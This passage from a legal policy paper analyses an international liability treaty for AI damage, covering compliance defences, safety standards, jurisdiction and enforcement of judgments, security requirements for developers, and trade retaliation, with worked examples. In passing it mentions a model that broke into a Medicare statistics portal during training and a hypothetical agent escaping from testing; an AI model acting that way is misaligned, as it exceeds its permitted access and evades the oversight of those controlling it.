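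A full defence would also let defendants escape liability by meeting an outdated standard. The oil fund's list of safety treaties shows how slowly standards can change. According to IOPC Funds' *Decisión nº 002172* (1980), the 1974 convention on safety at sea replaced its 1960 predecessor on the list only from January 1981. IOPC Funds' *Decision ID 002288* (1986) records that amendments adopted in June 1983 were added to the list in May 1987, nearly four years later. The nuclear convention's simplified procedure for changing compensation amounts is no quicker. A single negative vote blocks a change. If there is none, states have up to 36 months to accept the change, and it takes effect a year after they all have. An AI standard that was four years old at the end of 2026 would date from the weeks after ChatGPT's release.

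If meeting a standard were a full defence against liability, a developer that had met it would have no financial reason to do better. American negligence law already avoids this problem to some extent. In a 1932 case that *Catastrophic Liability* describes, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A full defence would prevent courts from applying this reasoning to AI.

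The same paper warns about compliance that is only a formality. It cites research on how formal procedures in Japanese nuclear regulation let people overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster. It proposes that developers record how they dealt with dangers, including unexpected capabilities they found during training, and why they made those decisions. Such records would help a court more than a completed checklist. But a company's lawyers may advise its engineers to write down as little as possible, so the treaty should treat missing records as a breach.

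The case against making compliance a full defence seems stronger. Capping compliant developers' liability would give them most of the certainty they want and still leave victims some compensation. The treaty could also let a technical body update the standard. Each change would take effect after six months unless a third of the parties objected.

### What is available at the end of 2026

Four existing texts could serve as a starting point, but none is an agreed international rule with independent checks.

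| Standard | Who writes it | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, with outside experts | The AI Office |
| International technical standards | National standards bodies | Usually private auditors |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Each developer | Mainly the developer |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | An external auditor |

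The EU code comes closest, because a public authority can demand a developer's internal documents. But the code is only one way of meeting the AI Act's duties, so a developer that ignores it may still be obeying the law. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the Act gives this access only to EU authorities, and a hospital outside the EU would have no right to see the documents. Countries outside the EU also had no vote on the duties.

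The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has wider membership, with one body from each country. Its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company organises its work. A certificate under it can show that a developer has a process for assessing risks, but not that its latest model is safe to connect to a power grid.

Developers' own frameworks deal more directly with dangerous capabilities, but a company can rewrite its framework when the commitments become inconvenient. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. If each developer's liability cap depended on keeping its own promises, the company that promised least could most easily keep its cap.

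Six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed it.

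### Proposals for an agreed standard

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans for safety treaties and proposes one. Government AI safety institutes would test any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computing power, during development and with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

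This is roughly the independent check that the existing standards lack. A liability treaty could refer to the results, so that a developer that ignored an order to pause would lose its liability cap. Ignoring an order is also much easier to prove in court than a weak safety culture.

The proposals disagree widely about where regulation should begin. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Safety tests also have limits. The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe, and small changes to a test's wording can alter the result. Tests are more convincing when they show that a model cannot do something dangerous. The Medicare breach suggests that developers of the strongest models can no longer rely on the argument that their models are incapable of dangerous hacking. A treaty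 can sensibly require a developer to run the tests and act on the results, but it shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

An institute may also be unable to test models in depth unless they were developed in its own country. C would then have to accept A's results, which brings back the problem of a regulator favouring its own country's companies. C would find inspectors from an international body more credible, if A gave them access.

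In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States would get help with useful applications of AI in return for accepting a few firm limits, including a ban on systems that people cannot control or contain. The agency would also set standards and coordinate the response to emergencies. One proposed rule would help victims know whom to sue by requiring states to prevent the use of any AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

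Chesterman accepts that detailed worldwide regulation is unrealistic and that rules written in close contact with an industry may end up serving it. The history of nuclear regulation also suggests that tying liability to safety standards could take a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with non-binding safety standards, which countries used when writing their own laws. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 exposed the weaknesses of this system, states turned some of the standards into treaties. The clause linking compensation to nuclear safety came in 1997, forty years after the agency opened.

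### One breach in the invented case

Suppose A has joined both treaties, and the safety standard requires developers to test agents on a simulated power grid before release. The developer skips the test, and the agent later accidentally causes the €20 billion disaster. The liability cap is €700 million, public money brings the total to €1.5 billion, and an industry pool adds €8.5 billion. Both the public money and the pool pay out only if the developer is liable.

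| Rule | Developer pays if it ran the test | Victims' unpaid loss | Developer pays if it skipped the test | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cap in either case | €700 million | €10 billion | €700 million | €10 billion |
| Breach removes the cap | €700 million | €10 billion | €20 billion | None |
| Compliance is a full defence, with no cap otherwise | Nothing | €20 billion | €20 billion | None |

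With a conditional cap, skipping one test costs the developer €19.3 billion. The developer would argue that the agent would have passed the test, so the court might need the expert panel to run it on a saved copy of the model.

The hospitals should not have to wait for the court's ruling. The developer's insurer, the governments and the pool could pay the first €10 billion at once. If the court then found that the breach had contributed to the disaster, the developer would pay victims the other €10 billion and repay the €9.3 billion that the governments and the pool had advanced. Article IX.2 of the IAEA text already lets the reactor's home state pass a law to recover public money from an operator at fault.

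If A had joined neither treaty, skipping the test would add only €300 million to what the developer pays, because courts in B, C and D could remove its cap but could reach no more than the €1 billion it holds there.

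## Choosing the court and the law, and enforcing the judgment

A rule that makes the developer liable does little for the hospital in C until a court applies it and a court in A enforces the judgment. The general treaty on foreign judgments would probably not help the hospital, even if A joined it. The 1969 oil convention dealt with the same problem much better in two short articles. One specifies which courts may hear claims, the other covers enforcement, and an AI convention could copy most of both.

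### Where the victim can sue

The hospital can nearly always sue the developer in A, because courts generally have power over companies based in their own country. Suing in C is more convenient, since the doctors, the damaged equipment and the hospital's lawyers are all there. Many countries allow this when the damage occurred on their territory. In a 1976 case about French mines that discharged salt into the Rhine, the EU's Court of Justice let a Dutch plant nursery sue either in France, where the salt was discharged, or in the Netherlands, where the damage occurred.

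Some courts require more than local damage before they will hear a case. American judges usually look for evidence that a foreign defendant deliberately did business in their state or aimed its conduct there. That is hard to show when an AI agent picks its own target, because the developer may never have had a customer in C.

Even a court with power over the developer may decline the case under forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a claim if another country's courts are available and clearly better placed to hear it. A developer sued at home can use the doctrine to send the case abroad, as OpenAI has tried to do.

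### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. In March the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in the province's Supreme Court, alleging that the company knew the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan the shooting. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police months before the shooting but did not, according to Fortune (2026).

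Other victims went to California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Their law firm filed seven suits there in April. It told CP24 (2026) that it did so because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and the largest punitive award in Canadian history is $1.5 million. The firm added that British Columbia does not let the estates of murdered children claim, and that in most cases the children's relatives cannot recover anything either. John Rice, a partner at the firm, makes a similar comparison in Canadian Lawyer's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the shooting, including students, filed another thirty complaints in San Francisco on 2 September. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has also hired lawyers in both places and wants support for rebuilding, including a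 new school.

OpenAI has asked the American judge to send the cases to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), it argues that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena, and that much of the evidence on causation is there too. *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, a 1981 case about a plane crash in Scotland, helps OpenAI. The US Supreme Court let the American manufacturers move the claims to Scottish courts, even though Scottish law was less generous to the victims' families. The Tumbler Ridge families' best reply is probably that the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew is in California.

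Each side here prefers the other's home courts, which a drafter might not expect. A convention that sent every claim to the place of the damage would have given OpenAI what it is asking for. Such a convention should at least require the developer to accept the jurisdiction of C's courts and provide security for the judgment before A's courts send a case there. Otherwise the victims could win in C and then have to return to A to start new proceedings to enforce the judgment.

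### Contract terms that name a court

AI companies often put a clause in their terms of use that sends all disputes to a court near their headquarters. The hospital has no contract with the developer of the agent that attacked it, so such a clause should not bind it. But if its staff used the same developer's chatbot to write letters, the developer could argue that the hospital accepted the clause for every dispute related to the developer's models. The argument is weak, but it could delay the case and later give A's courts a reason to refuse to enforce the judgment.

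The convention should make choice-of-court clauses ineffective against victims of covered damage, unless the victim agreed to the clause after the damage occurred. Developers and deployers should stay free to choose a court for claims against each other, because they can negotiate the clause in advance. The 2005 convention on choice of court agreements already supports such choices. Conflict of Laws, an academic website, reported in March 2026 that this treaty bound 38 states and the European Union.

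### Which country's law applies

The choice of court does not settle which law the judge will apply. A judge in California could keep the Tumbler Ridge cases and still apply Canadian law to the damages.

The EU's Rome II Regulation, which courts in every member state except Denmark apply, shows how such rules work. Under Article 4, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the event that caused it happened or where its indirect consequences are felt. If C and D are both in the EU, the hospital in C therefore sues under C's law and the hospital in D under D's, although the developer trained the model in A. A parent company abroad that loses dividends does not change this. If a flaw injured patients in ten countries, their claims could fall under ten different laws. Tran notes that countries' standards of compensation also differ.

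The regulation allows some exceptions to this rule. A court can apply the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case, for example because the parties already had a contract. For defective products, the first option under Article 5 is the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there. A developer would dispute whether a model that a deployer runs in B was ever marketed in C. Under Article 17, the court also takes account, so far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the event that caused the harm happened. The developer could therefore cite its compliance with A's rules as a relevant fact, but C's law would still apply.

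Data loss is harder to locate when the hospital keeps its records on a rented server abroad. The server's location is little help to a court, since the hosting company may have chosen it for cheap electricity and may keep copies elsewhere. The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem of jurisdiction in *eDate Advertising* (2011), where it let people whose personal rights a website had infringed sue for all their damage where they had their centre of interests, usually their home. The same reasoning supports treating lost data as damage in the hospital's country.

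Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy, so EU courts use their own national rules to choose the applicable law for a claim like that of the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to bribery.

An AI convention's common rules would remove most of these questions, but would leave gaps, such as how much a court awards for pain or which relatives may claim. The simplest way to fill them is to apply the law of the place of damage, but the Canadian limits show that the content of that law can determine whether a claim is worth bringing. For environmental damage, Rome II lets the victim choose instead the law of the place where the event that caused the damage happened. If an AI convention did the same, developers would object that victims would always pick whichever law made developers pay more. The convention might do better to set a few minimum rights itself, starting with parents'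 right to claim for the death of a child.

### Testing the Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) drafts treaties on private disputes that cross borders. Its *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), in force since September 2023, requires the courts of each party to enforce the others' judgments without reopening the merits. But a judgment qualifies only if it is connected to the country that gave it in one of the ways listed in Article 5. The table shows how the most relevant of these apply to a judgment from C against the developer.

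| Connection with C | Would the hospital's judgment qualify? |
|---|---|
| The developer is based in C | No |
| The claim arises from the activities of the developer's branch in C | Only if such a branch exists and is not a separate company |
| The developer accepted the court, or argued the merits without objecting in time | Unlikely if it has good lawyers |
| The parties agreed, without excluding other courts, that C's courts could hear the dispute | No, since they have no contract |
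| The act directly causing physical injury or damage to tangible property occurred in C | Disputed |

C's judgment therefore qualifies only if it meets the ground in the last row. The *Garcimartín-Saumier Report*, the official commentary, explains that this ground depends only on where the act or omission occurred, not where the victim suffered the harm. If a foreign manufacturer's defective design injures someone in C, the act may have taken place at the manufacturer's base, in which case C's judgment does not qualify. By analogy, A's court could hold that the act was the training of the model in A.

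The hospital could reply that the developer failed to warn people in C, since the commentary accepts that a failure to warn may occur where the product is sold or used. This argument is stronger for a patient who used a medical chatbot than for a hospital that never bought anything from the developer. The hospital could also argue that the direct cause was the agent's command, which took effect on a network in C. This is a reasonable argument because the wording does not require a human act. But an agent is not a legal person, and a court in A could easily decide that only the developer's own conduct counts.

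Even a favourable reading of this ground would cover only part of the loss. Garcimartín and Saumier explain that it excludes losses unconnected to physical injury or damage to tangible property, which rules out most claims for deleted records and for income lost by an undamaged factory. Suppose C suffered €12 billion of the €20 billion loss and D the other €8 billion, and a quarter of each country's loss came from injuries and damaged equipment. The table shows how much of a €12 billion judgment from C the courts of A would have to enforce if liability has no cap.

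| Treaty that binds both A and C | Enforceable amount |
|---|---|
| Hague convention, if A's court places the act in A | Nothing |
| Hague convention, if A's court places the act in C | €3 billion |
| AI convention that covers all the economic loss and requires enforcement | €12 billion |

Holding both companies liable would not make a judgment easier to enforce against the developer under the Hague Convention. The court asked to enforce it must check separately whether each defendant has the required connection to the country that issued it, so a judgment from B could qualify for enforcement against the deployer based there but not against the developer.

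### Other ways to resist enforcement

A court can still refuse to enforce a judgment that meets Article 5. Article 10 lets it refuse damages that do not compensate for actual loss, including punitive damages, so Weil's extra damages for near misses would in practice be unenforceable abroad. Article 7 allows refusal if the claimant sued in breach of an agreement to use another court, or on grounds of public policy, which include "infringements of security or sovereignty". A could invoke that ground if C's court had presumed facts against a developer whose logs had been classified by its government.

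Under Article 7, the side that sues first also has an advantage. Soon after the disaster, the developer could ask a court in A to declare that it owes the hospital nothing. If that case began before the hospital's and had a close connection with A, A's courts could postpone or refuse enforcement of the hospital's judgment while the developer's case was pending. If the developer won, A's courts could refuse enforcement permanently because the two judgments conflicted.

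The convention also would not stop the developer from moving its money during the case, because orders that freeze assets do not count as judgments. It applies only if it was in effect between both countries when the hospital sued, so the hospital would not benefit if A joined later. A could also join but declare under Article 18 that it will not apply the convention to a specific matter in which it has a strong interest, and a carefully worded declaration might exclude claims about AI.

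The convention's largest gap is in membership. In July 2026 HCCH listed as parties the European Union and its member states except Denmark, and the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States has signed but not ratified, and neither China nor Canada has signed. The Tumbler Ridge families therefore could not use the convention to enforce a Canadian judgment in California. Article 15 leaves countries free to enforce foreign judgments under their own law, and the families would have to rely on the law that applies in California.

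### Current work at the Hague Conference

The HCCH is not drafting anything on AI liability. In March 2026, its governing council told the secretariat to keep monitoring AI and other digital topics and to report in 2027 (HCCH, *Conclusions & Decisions*, 2026). The council would have to approve any work beyond monitoring.

A separate project on lawsuits that run in several countries at once could matter more. Under its draft, a court without a listed connection to the case would have to give way to a court that had one. HCCH's *Working Group on Jurisdiction* (2025) describes two changes that would suit AI claims. The experts agreed to cover loss of intangible property, which might include deleted records. They also added, for further discussion, a connection with the country where the harm occurred. It would apply if the defendant had specifically directed its conduct there, and a similar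 connection would apply if the defendant had deliberately served that country's market. A criminal who aimed an agent at C would meet the first test, but a developer whose agent chose C by itself could argue that it had directed nothing there.

The project would not close the enforcement gap. The working group recognised that some judgments from courts with these new connections might not qualify under the 2019 convention. HCCH's public consultation paper also keeps a primary role for forum non conveniens, so motions like OpenAI's would continue. The council will decide whether to advance the draft at its meeting on 2–5 March 2027 (HCCH, *Council on General Affairs and Policy*).

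### The oil convention's answer

The convention text in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide is much simpler. Under Article IX, victims could sue only in the countries that suffered the pollution or took measures to prevent it, and each of those countries had to give its courts the power to hear such claims. Under Article X, every other party had to recognise a final judgment unless the claimant had obtained it by fraud or the defendant had not received reasonable notice and a fair chance to present its case. The convention had no public policy exception and no test of where the shipowner had acted.

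With those clauses, the hospital would sue in C and then ask a court in A to enforce the judgment, which the developer would have very few grounds to resist. The Hague convention would not prevent this, because Article 23 lets a later treaty govern judgments between countries that have joined both.

A would probably ask for a public policy exception before signing. That is fair, since a judge in C may sympathise with local hospitals and resent a rich foreign company. But a broad exception would let A's courts reject any judgment they disliked. A tolerable compromise would let courts refuse enforcement for serious procedural unfairness, and state that strict liability, presumptions and the size of a compensatory award are not reasons to refuse.

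The nuclear rule, which sends claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, would be a worse model. With an AI agent, lawyers would argue over whether the accident happened where the agent was trained, where its server was, or where it caused harm such as a blackout.

Whether victims should also be able to sue in the developer's home court depends partly on the cap. That court can order disclosure and seize assets directly, and it may award more. Turner cites the mass litigation in England over Brazil's Mariana dam disaster to show how large such claims can become. If victims share a capped fund, however, those who can afford to sue in the developer's home court might win larger awards for the same injuries and take a larger share of the fund. A capped convention should therefore limit claims to the courts of the place where the damage occurred. An uncapped convention can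 also allow claims in the developer's home court, provided that each victim can choose only once.

### Victims in several countries

When judgments are easy to enforce abroad, victims whose courts rule first can leave nothing for the others. Suppose A stays out of the convention, so that claimants can reach only the €1 billion that the developer holds in B, C and D. If C's courts finish first, C's claimants can take all of it, and D's courts have to help them seize the assets in D. D's hospitals then get nothing because D's courts took longer to rule.

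The 1969 oil convention avoided this race by linking the shipowner's cap to a single fund. The owner deposited the full amount of the cap with one court, and only that court could divide it among victims, in proportion to their established claims. Victims then could not claim the owner's other assets, provided they had access to that court and the money was available. Divided this way, a €700 million cap would give C's claimants €420 million and D's €280 million.

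Two details of the oil rule need changing for AI. The shipowner could choose among the courts where victims had sued, and a developer with the same choice might pick the slowest. Naming the country with the most damage, or using the convention's own secretariat, would be better. The oil rule also depends on a cap, so if liability is uncapped, the treaty should require courts that seize a developer's assets to pay them into a common account, to be held there until the deadline for claims has passed. Dividing the €1 billion this way would give C's claimants €600 million and D's €400 million, or 5 per cent of their losses.

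Courts in C and D could still reach opposite conclusions about what the agent did. The first final ruling could bind all parties, but D's hospitals might then lose because of a badly argued case in C. If the ruling bound only the developer, it would have to win in every country, while the victims would need to win in just one. Relying on the expert panel's findings, which either side could challenge, seems fairer than either option.

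### An international tribunal

A single tribunal for all claims would prevent the race to court and conflicting rulings. It could also hire judges who understand AI, which would help countries whose courts have little money or experience. Getting states to create it would be difficult.

The Council of Europe's planned claims commission for Ukraine, which will decide claims for damage from Russia's invasion, is a current example. By mid-September 2026 forty countries had signed its founding convention, but only nine and the European Union had ratified it, and it needs 25 ratifications, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026). A separate register is already collecting claims, which is worth copying. A register could open within days of an AI disaster, record each loss while the evidence is fresh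 and stop the time limits for claims from running, whichever body later decides them.

A tribunal would also need national courts to enforce its awards. Arbitration might help, because the United States and China both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards. But the developer must consent to arbitration, and both countries apply the convention only to disputes they regard as commercial, which may exclude a hospital's claim for an injured patient. A tribunal is therefore better as an option for very large disasters, while the courts of the countries where the damage occurred handle everything else.

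## Reaching developers in countries that do not join

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If A stays out, its courts have no obligation under the treaty to the hospital in C, however many other states join. The oil convention depended much less on any one country than an AI convention would. Under Article XV of the 1969 text in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, it could enter into force once eight states had joined, including five with at least a million tons of tankers each. An AI convention could hardly require five states with large frontier developers, because most of those companies are in the United States and China.

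Parties to the convention could ban the sale or use of a frontier model on their territory unless its developer held financial security, accepted the jurisdiction of their courts and named a local agent to receive court papers. A developer could meet these conditions even if its own government refused to join the convention.

### The rule for ships entering port

The 1969 oil convention used access to ports in much the same way. Article VII(11) required each member country to ensure that any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk, "wherever registered", had insurance when it entered or left that country's ports. Owners from countries that had not joined therefore had to buy insurance or use ports in other non-member countries.

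Insurance is the most useful of the three conditions because Article VII(8) let victims sue the insurer directly. Under the same rule for AI, if the developer's insurer is in B, the hospital could collect without any help from A. The insurer could not use the shipowner's bankruptcy as a reason to refuse payment, and the money was available only for pollution claims, so the owner's other creditors could not take it. A policy also had to require at least three months' notice to the authorities before it could end early. For AI, that notice would give regulators time to stop deployers from using the model.

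An AI treaty should not let insurers refuse to pay when a developer caused the harm by wilful misconduct, as oil insurers could when a shipowner did. That defence might cover releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. The treaty should also let any party issue an insurance certificate that the others accept. A ship's certificate came from the country where it was registered, but a country outside the treaty would have no reason to issue certificates for its developers.

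The other two conditions add less. If the developer has accepted the jurisdiction of C's courts, it can't dispute it there, but A still has no treaty duty to enforce the judgment. With a local agent, the hospital would not have to serve papers through A's authorities, and the agent could also keep a copy of the developer's logs within reach of C's courts.

The port comparison is imperfect because a tanker has to dock, whereas a model can serve users in C from a server anywhere. The parties would therefore have to enforce the rule mainly against companies on their own territory, such as deployers, hosting firms and app stores.

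### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the closest AI proposal, places the condition on the developer's country. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation met common safety standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The proposal excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

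National regulators would license large training runs, the companies behind them and large data centres. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A liability convention could borrow this restriction, which would give a developer in country A that rents servers in country B a second reason to post security.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) explains that the plan has a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually prefer to let others do the punishing, but under the strong form they would have to act together to stop enforcement. Trager and colleagues admit that the strong form would take more political will to launch, and that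 if one key state left, others might follow until the plan fell back to the basic form or ended.

One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls. They report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though they note that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess. The figures suggest that many governments will change their laws to avoid exclusion from foreign markets. It is less clear whether the United States or China would do so.

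The plan mainly covers safety rules and leaves liability to national legislatures. Drafters could add a requirement that certified countries enforce one another's judgments. This would put more pressure on A than a condition on companies would, because all of A's developers would lose access to the market. But if A still refused, the plan would shut out even a developer willing to post security, and this would not provide any money for victims. For a liability convention, a condition on companies seems better because it can work without A's cooperation.

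### The size of the joint market

A developer will place security only if the market is worth more to it than the cost of the security. Suppose the yearly cost is 4 per cent of the amount secured. A developer that makes €300 million a year in B, C and D could then place at most €7.5 billion before leaving became the better choice. If it made only €30 million a year there, the limit would be €750 million, barely above the nuclear minimum. Securing the whole €20 billion would be worthwhile only if it made at least €800 million a year in the three countries.

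If one certificate is valid in every party state, each new member increases the profit a developer would lose by refusing to comply, without requiring another deposit. It would make a large difference if the EU joined. If only a few small countries joined, developers might withdraw from those markets. A developer might also refuse terms it could afford, for fear that countries with larger markets would demand the same.

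The parties are also worse off if a developer leaves. Hospitals in C might lose a diagnostic model that works better than any alternative, and their patients would get worse care every day, whereas the disaster might never happen.

### Models that nobody sells in the market

An open-weight developer may have no sales for the parties to block. The parties could instead require hosting firms and large deployers to hold the security, although someone running a private copy would probably escape this requirement. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a meeting of experts about a law the UK was then planning, recommends offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification so that they take part. A small laboratory might welcome a free evaluation, but it would be very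 unlikely to deposit billions of euros in return.

Access through third countries is harder to stop. Suppose the developer withdraws from B, and the deployer there buys an office assistant that runs on the same model from a company in a state outside the convention. Under the supply-chain rule that Trager and colleagues propose, B would ban the assistant too, but its officials might never learn which model it used. A simpler rule would make the deployer prove which models it uses, and hold it liable for the developer's share if it uses one without financial security. The EU's liability for importers works similarly. However, the deployer has far less money to pay claims than the developer.

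A ban on sales also does not stop harm from a model that is not on sale. The model that broke into the Medicare statistics portal was still in training, so Australia had no sale to block. But Australia could have let the company sell ChatGPT only if it secured everything it did, including testing. The certificate should therefore cover the developer rather than a named model.

Market access still gives party states no leverage over a developer that does no business in any of them. Caputo and colleagues suggest applying the UK law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Such a clause would give C's courts a legal basis to act, but no assets to seize. Caputo and colleagues also warn against asserting too much power abroad.

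### Trade-law limits

World Trade Organization rules on services generally forbid a member country from favouring one member's companies over another's. In sectors it has agreed to open, a member also can't favour its own companies. It may depart from these rules where necessary to protect human life or health, but not in a way that discriminates arbitrarily.

A security requirement for every developer, including those in B, C and D, should be fairly easy to defend. A ban on all AI from A would be much harder to defend, since it would exclude a careful company because of its government. Some trade agreements forbid countries from requiring a local office, so the agent should be a person or firm authorised to accept court papers rather than a branch.

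The amount of security is harder to settle. Courts in party states can seize nearly everything a developer based in B owns, but only the €1 billion that A's developer holds there. That justifies asking A's developer for more security, but A would call this discrimination. The convention could avoid naming countries by basing the amount on how much of each developer's property the parties' courts can seize. A's developers would still usually have to deposit more, but they could reduce the amount by keeping more assets in party states.

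### How the United States has responded to foreign technology rules

Even a rule that complies with trade law can provoke retaliation. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

In 2026 the main target was the EU. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation into the EU's laws on digital markets and online services (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days after that report, CBS News quoted Trump accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies (*Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He announced an investigation under Section 301 of the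 Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs over foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

The European Commission had just fined Google €890 million, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The United States later announced it would join Elon Musk's legal challenge to a €120 million fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

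Section 301 tariffs have no maximum rate and no time limit, according to Mondaq's *New Tariffs To Replace IEEPA*. The government has relied on them more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under an emergency law. A separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity began on 11 March 2026. On 25 November, the government proposed extra tariffs of up to 15 per cent on EU goods, or 20 per cent if talks fail, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). At that pace, the technology investigation would reach the same stage in April 2027. No outcome appears to be public yet.

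These disputes concern taxes, fines and market rules, not compensation for victims. The US government might find it harder to object to a foreign hospital's claim for damage caused by an American model. But developers would have to post security before anyone was hurt, and most of the developers affected would be American, so the US seems likely to respond in a similar way. Canada gave in to the US threats, while the EU fined Google despite them. A small state acting alone would be in a weaker position than either.

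Retaliation could easily cost more than the convention is worth in compensation. Suppose B, C and D export €100 billion of goods a year to A, and the condition secures an extra €5 billion for a disaster with a 2 per cent annual chance. The expected extra compensation is €100 million a year. A 15 per cent tariff on those exports would come to €15 billion a year if trade did not fall. Even if exporters bore only a tenth of it, they would lose €1.5 billion a year, 15 times as much. The calculation leaves out any disasters the convention prevents and the tariff's cost to A's own consumers, but a trade minister in C would still be right to raise the risk of retaliation.

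The parties could make retaliation less effective by requiring every member to apply the condition unless they vote jointly to suspend it. No single government could then escape a tariff by dropping the condition. The retaliating country might instead promise to spare the first member to leave the treaty. It could also restrict exports of its models or chips. Trager and colleagues treat export controls as a way for participants to press outsiders, but an outsider that is a leading supplier can use them against the participants.

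### The lever applied to state A

Suppose B, C and D require €5 billion of security, covering all of a developer's models and held in a party state. At 4 per cent a year, this costs A's developer €200 million, which cuts its annual profit in the three countries from €300 million to €100 million. If it stays, it also keeps its €1 billion of assets there. The deployer in B has its €300 million of insurance, and both companies are liable for the €20 billion loss.

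| What happens | Money within reach of victims |
|---|---|
| The parties set no condition | €1.3 billion |
| The developer places the security | €6.3 billion |
| The developer leaves, but B's deployer reaches the model through a third country | €300 million |
| The agent escapes from testing, and the developer has placed the security | €6 billion |
| The agent escapes from testing, and the developer has no business in B, C or D | Nothing |

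If the developer posts the security, a family that lost €40,000 receives €12,600 instead of €2,600, but still bears more than two-thirds of the loss.

The condition does harm if the developer leaves B but its model stays in use there. The developer takes its €1 billion out of B, and the family receives only €600. A withdrawal that also ended use of the model in B would at least have prevented this accident, because the deployer could not have run the agent.

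The parties could detect failure before any disaster by measuring how much of the frontier AI used on their territory comes from developers without financial security. Regular audits of large deployers would give a rough estimate. The condition would have failed if most use still came from such developers two years after it took effect, or if the parties had suspended it to escape a tariff.

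## What AI-producing and AI-exposed states want from a treaty

Other countries can press an AI-producing state's developers to post security, but only that state's government can bind its courts. No government has publicly committed for or against a liability treaty, so drafters have to use what each would pay and receive to infer what it would want. The closest thing to a stated demand came at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, someone asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes.

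### Who would pay and who would receive

The table divides the world into five groups. The shares are invented. It assumes that AI does €1 billion of damage a year, that the treaty makes developers pay for all of it, and that every developer's damage falls on the five groups in the same proportions. It leaves out payments within a group.

| Group | Damage its developers cause | Damage it suffers | Pays abroad | Receives from abroad | Balance |
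|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 25% | €450 million | €100 million | −€350 million |
| China | 25% | 20% | €200 million | €150 million | −€50 million |
| European Union | 9% | 20% | €72 million | €182 million | +€110 million |
| Middle powers with some AI industry | 6% | 15% | €51 million | €141 million | +€90 million |
| States that only use AI | 0% | 20% | €0 | €200 million | +€200 million |

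In this example, American companies cause €600 million of damage. Three-quarters of it falls on other countries, so the companies pay €450 million abroad. Americans suffer €250 million of damage, but foreign companies cause only 40 per cent of it and so pay them €100 million. The United States therefore loses €350 million a year. A cap would reduce this loss but not eliminate it; if every payment were halved, the United States would still lose €175 million.

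China comes close to breaking even, because it would collect €120 million a year from American developers alone. On these figures, it has much less reason than the United States to stay out of the convention. The result depends on how widely people abroad use Chinese models and whether foreign courts could trace damage to the developers of open-weight ones.

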